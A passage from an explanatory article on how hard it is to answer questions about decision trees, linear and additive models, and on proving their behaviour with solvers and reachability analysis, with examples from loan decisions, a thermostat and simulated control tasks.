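| What is the smallest change to this case that reverses the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
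| Is this set of facts sufficient for the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Which sufficient reason has the fewest facts? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The terms have these meanings:

- *Easy* (polynomial time): the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- *NP-complete*: one can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one.
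- *coNP-complete*: one can quickly check a counterexample, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always shows there is none.
- *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*: even checking a proposed solution is a coNP-complete problem.
- *#P-complete*: one has to count all the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

Trees and linear models are both easier to question than neural networks, but which of the two is easier depends on the question. Counting cases is easy for a tree because each case ends at exactly one leaf, so a computer can add up the counts from the leaves. Finding the shortest reason for a decision is easy for a linear model because a computer can rank the facts by how much each supports the decision, which it can't do for a tree. For example, suppose someone has all three problems on the loan card, and the cut-off is 4. Knowing about the late payment guarantees only 3 points, but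 also knowing either of the other facts guarantees 5, so the shortest reason has two facts.

These results describe the worst case as models grow. For a tree with five leaves, a computer can still try every set of facts in an instant. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

Later work shows that a model can easily lose these advantages. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), combining just five linear models can make the shortest sufficient reason as hard to find as it is for a neural network. For additive models, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz found that questions about changes and sufficient reasons are easy for any curve if each input takes only a few values. If inputs can take any value in a range, the questions remain easy for smooth curves but become hard for curves that come from neural networks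 or large collections of trees. The hard part is finding a curve's highest and lowest points. This is simple for a staircase curve once software has listed its steps, as it must to plot the curve.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses a common criticism of sufficient reasons, that they are too strict. A reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, so it may include nearly all the facts just to rule out a few strange cases. A looser definition requires only that the facts lead to the decision with a probability of, say, 95%. But such reasons are harder to find, because adding a fact can make the actual decision less likely. Suppose all eight combinations on the loan card are equally common. The card refuses an applicant with a late payment, another loan and an old job. It refuses half of all combinations, but only a quarter of those with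 an old job. A computer therefore can't rely on dropping facts one by one, and finding even a reason from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard for trees. Surprisingly, the version that averages over all cases, instead of explaining one decision, is easy for trees.

### Proofs about programs

A program with thresholds can have infinitely many inputs, so no computer can list them all. A *solver* works with the conditions themselves, and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. For example, it could check whether the loan tree ever refuses a person who earns at least 2,000 and has a debt share of at most 20%. With thresholds of 1,800 and 30%, the solver would prove that the tree never does. With thresholds of 2,600 and 45%, it would find a counterexample, such as applicant 3, who earns 2,100 and has a debt share of 15%.

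Solvers can also establish what a tree's structure guarantees before anyone has chosen its numbers. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) leaves the numbers blank and has a solver decide whether any values would produce a given set of decisions. For example, a solver could confirm that no thresholds let the loan tree refuse applicant 8 and grant a loan to the poorer and more indebted applicant 7. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses a solver to search for small trees that provably work in every environment on a list.

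When a program acts repeatedly, a proof has to follow the consequences of each action. *Reachability analysis* does this for whole sets of situations at once. Take an invented thermostat:

```
if temperature < t:   heat, which adds 1.5 degrees
else:                 stay off, which loses 1 degree
```

Suppose the room starts somewhere between 18 and 21 degrees and must never exceed 22. With t = 19, temperatures from 18 up to 19 rise to between 19.5 and 20.5, and those from 19 to 21 fall to between 18 and 20. Every result is between 18 and 21, so the room never leaves that range. If t is raised to 21 and nothing else changes, the room can exceed the limit, because a room at 20.9 degrees heats up to 22.4.

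*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to trees that control simulated machines. In one task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must build up speed by rolling back and forth. The controller counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The software divides the starting positions into 16,384 intervals. At each step, it splits a set of possible situations at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece gets a single action, and calculates where each piece goes next.

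If some piece fails to reach the goal, the software traces it back to earlier situations and retrains the tree on those. In 53 of 60 runs, this turned a tree that had failed the check into one that provably reaches the goal every time. The runs include pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees, so fewer than 60 were independent. Such a proof is a far stronger guarantee than anyone could get by reading the tree or watching it drive.

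The second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, was harder. Retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of 200. None of the trees with nearly perfect scores passed the check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. A tree that fails the check may still keep the pole balanced, because when the software can't describe a set of situations exactly, it uses a slightly larger set, which may include situations that never occur. A verdict of "safe" is still a proof, since the larger set contains every situation in the exact one.

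Developers sometimes call a system verified when they have statistical evidence rather than a proof. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes its control policies as formally verified, but it checks them on random scenarios. If at least 1% of scenarios led to failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 random scenarios would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Passing such a test is good evidence that failures aren't common, but the test can easily miss a failure that occurs in one scenario in a million.

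Readability alone does not guarantee how a model will behave. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present a short program with 12 fitted numbers that chooses scheduling rules for a factory, and they say that people can understand, verify and edit it. But someone still has to state what the program must never do and prove that it doesn't. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) presents a decision tree for running a power grid. The tree is easy to inspect, but in one test scenario it allowed a sharp overload, apparently because its branching conditions were too coarse to pick up small differences in the state of the grid. The paper recommends adding safeguards and says not to treat the tree as certified for safety.

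### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone thought to write down. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a simulated moon lander ever pushes itself toward the ground when already low. How to design questions that cover all the risks is, according to the paper, an open problem, and its experiments used random questions. In the pneumonia model, a computer could have confirmed at once that a history of chest pain lowers the predicted risk, but the researchers of the 1990s had no reason to check this.

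A proof also takes the numbers as given. For the French welfare score, a computer could prove that lowering the prefilled income on two forms never reduces a household's score. It could not prove that 2.9 is the right factor, because that depends on what inspectors find. Similarly, König and colleagues' proofs apply to the equations of a simulated car, which a real car might not follow.

A proof also cannot show how many people are close to a threshold. Raising the cut-off on the loan card from 4 to 5 changes the decision for one combination out of eight: another loan, a new job and no late payment. If 2% of applicants have that combination, the change affects 200 people in 10,000, but if 20% have it, the change affects 2,000. Counting combinations treats them all as equally common, much as a Sobol index depends on the ranges someone assumed. A lender can get the real figure by having the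 computer list the combinations whose decision changes and then counting the applicants in each.
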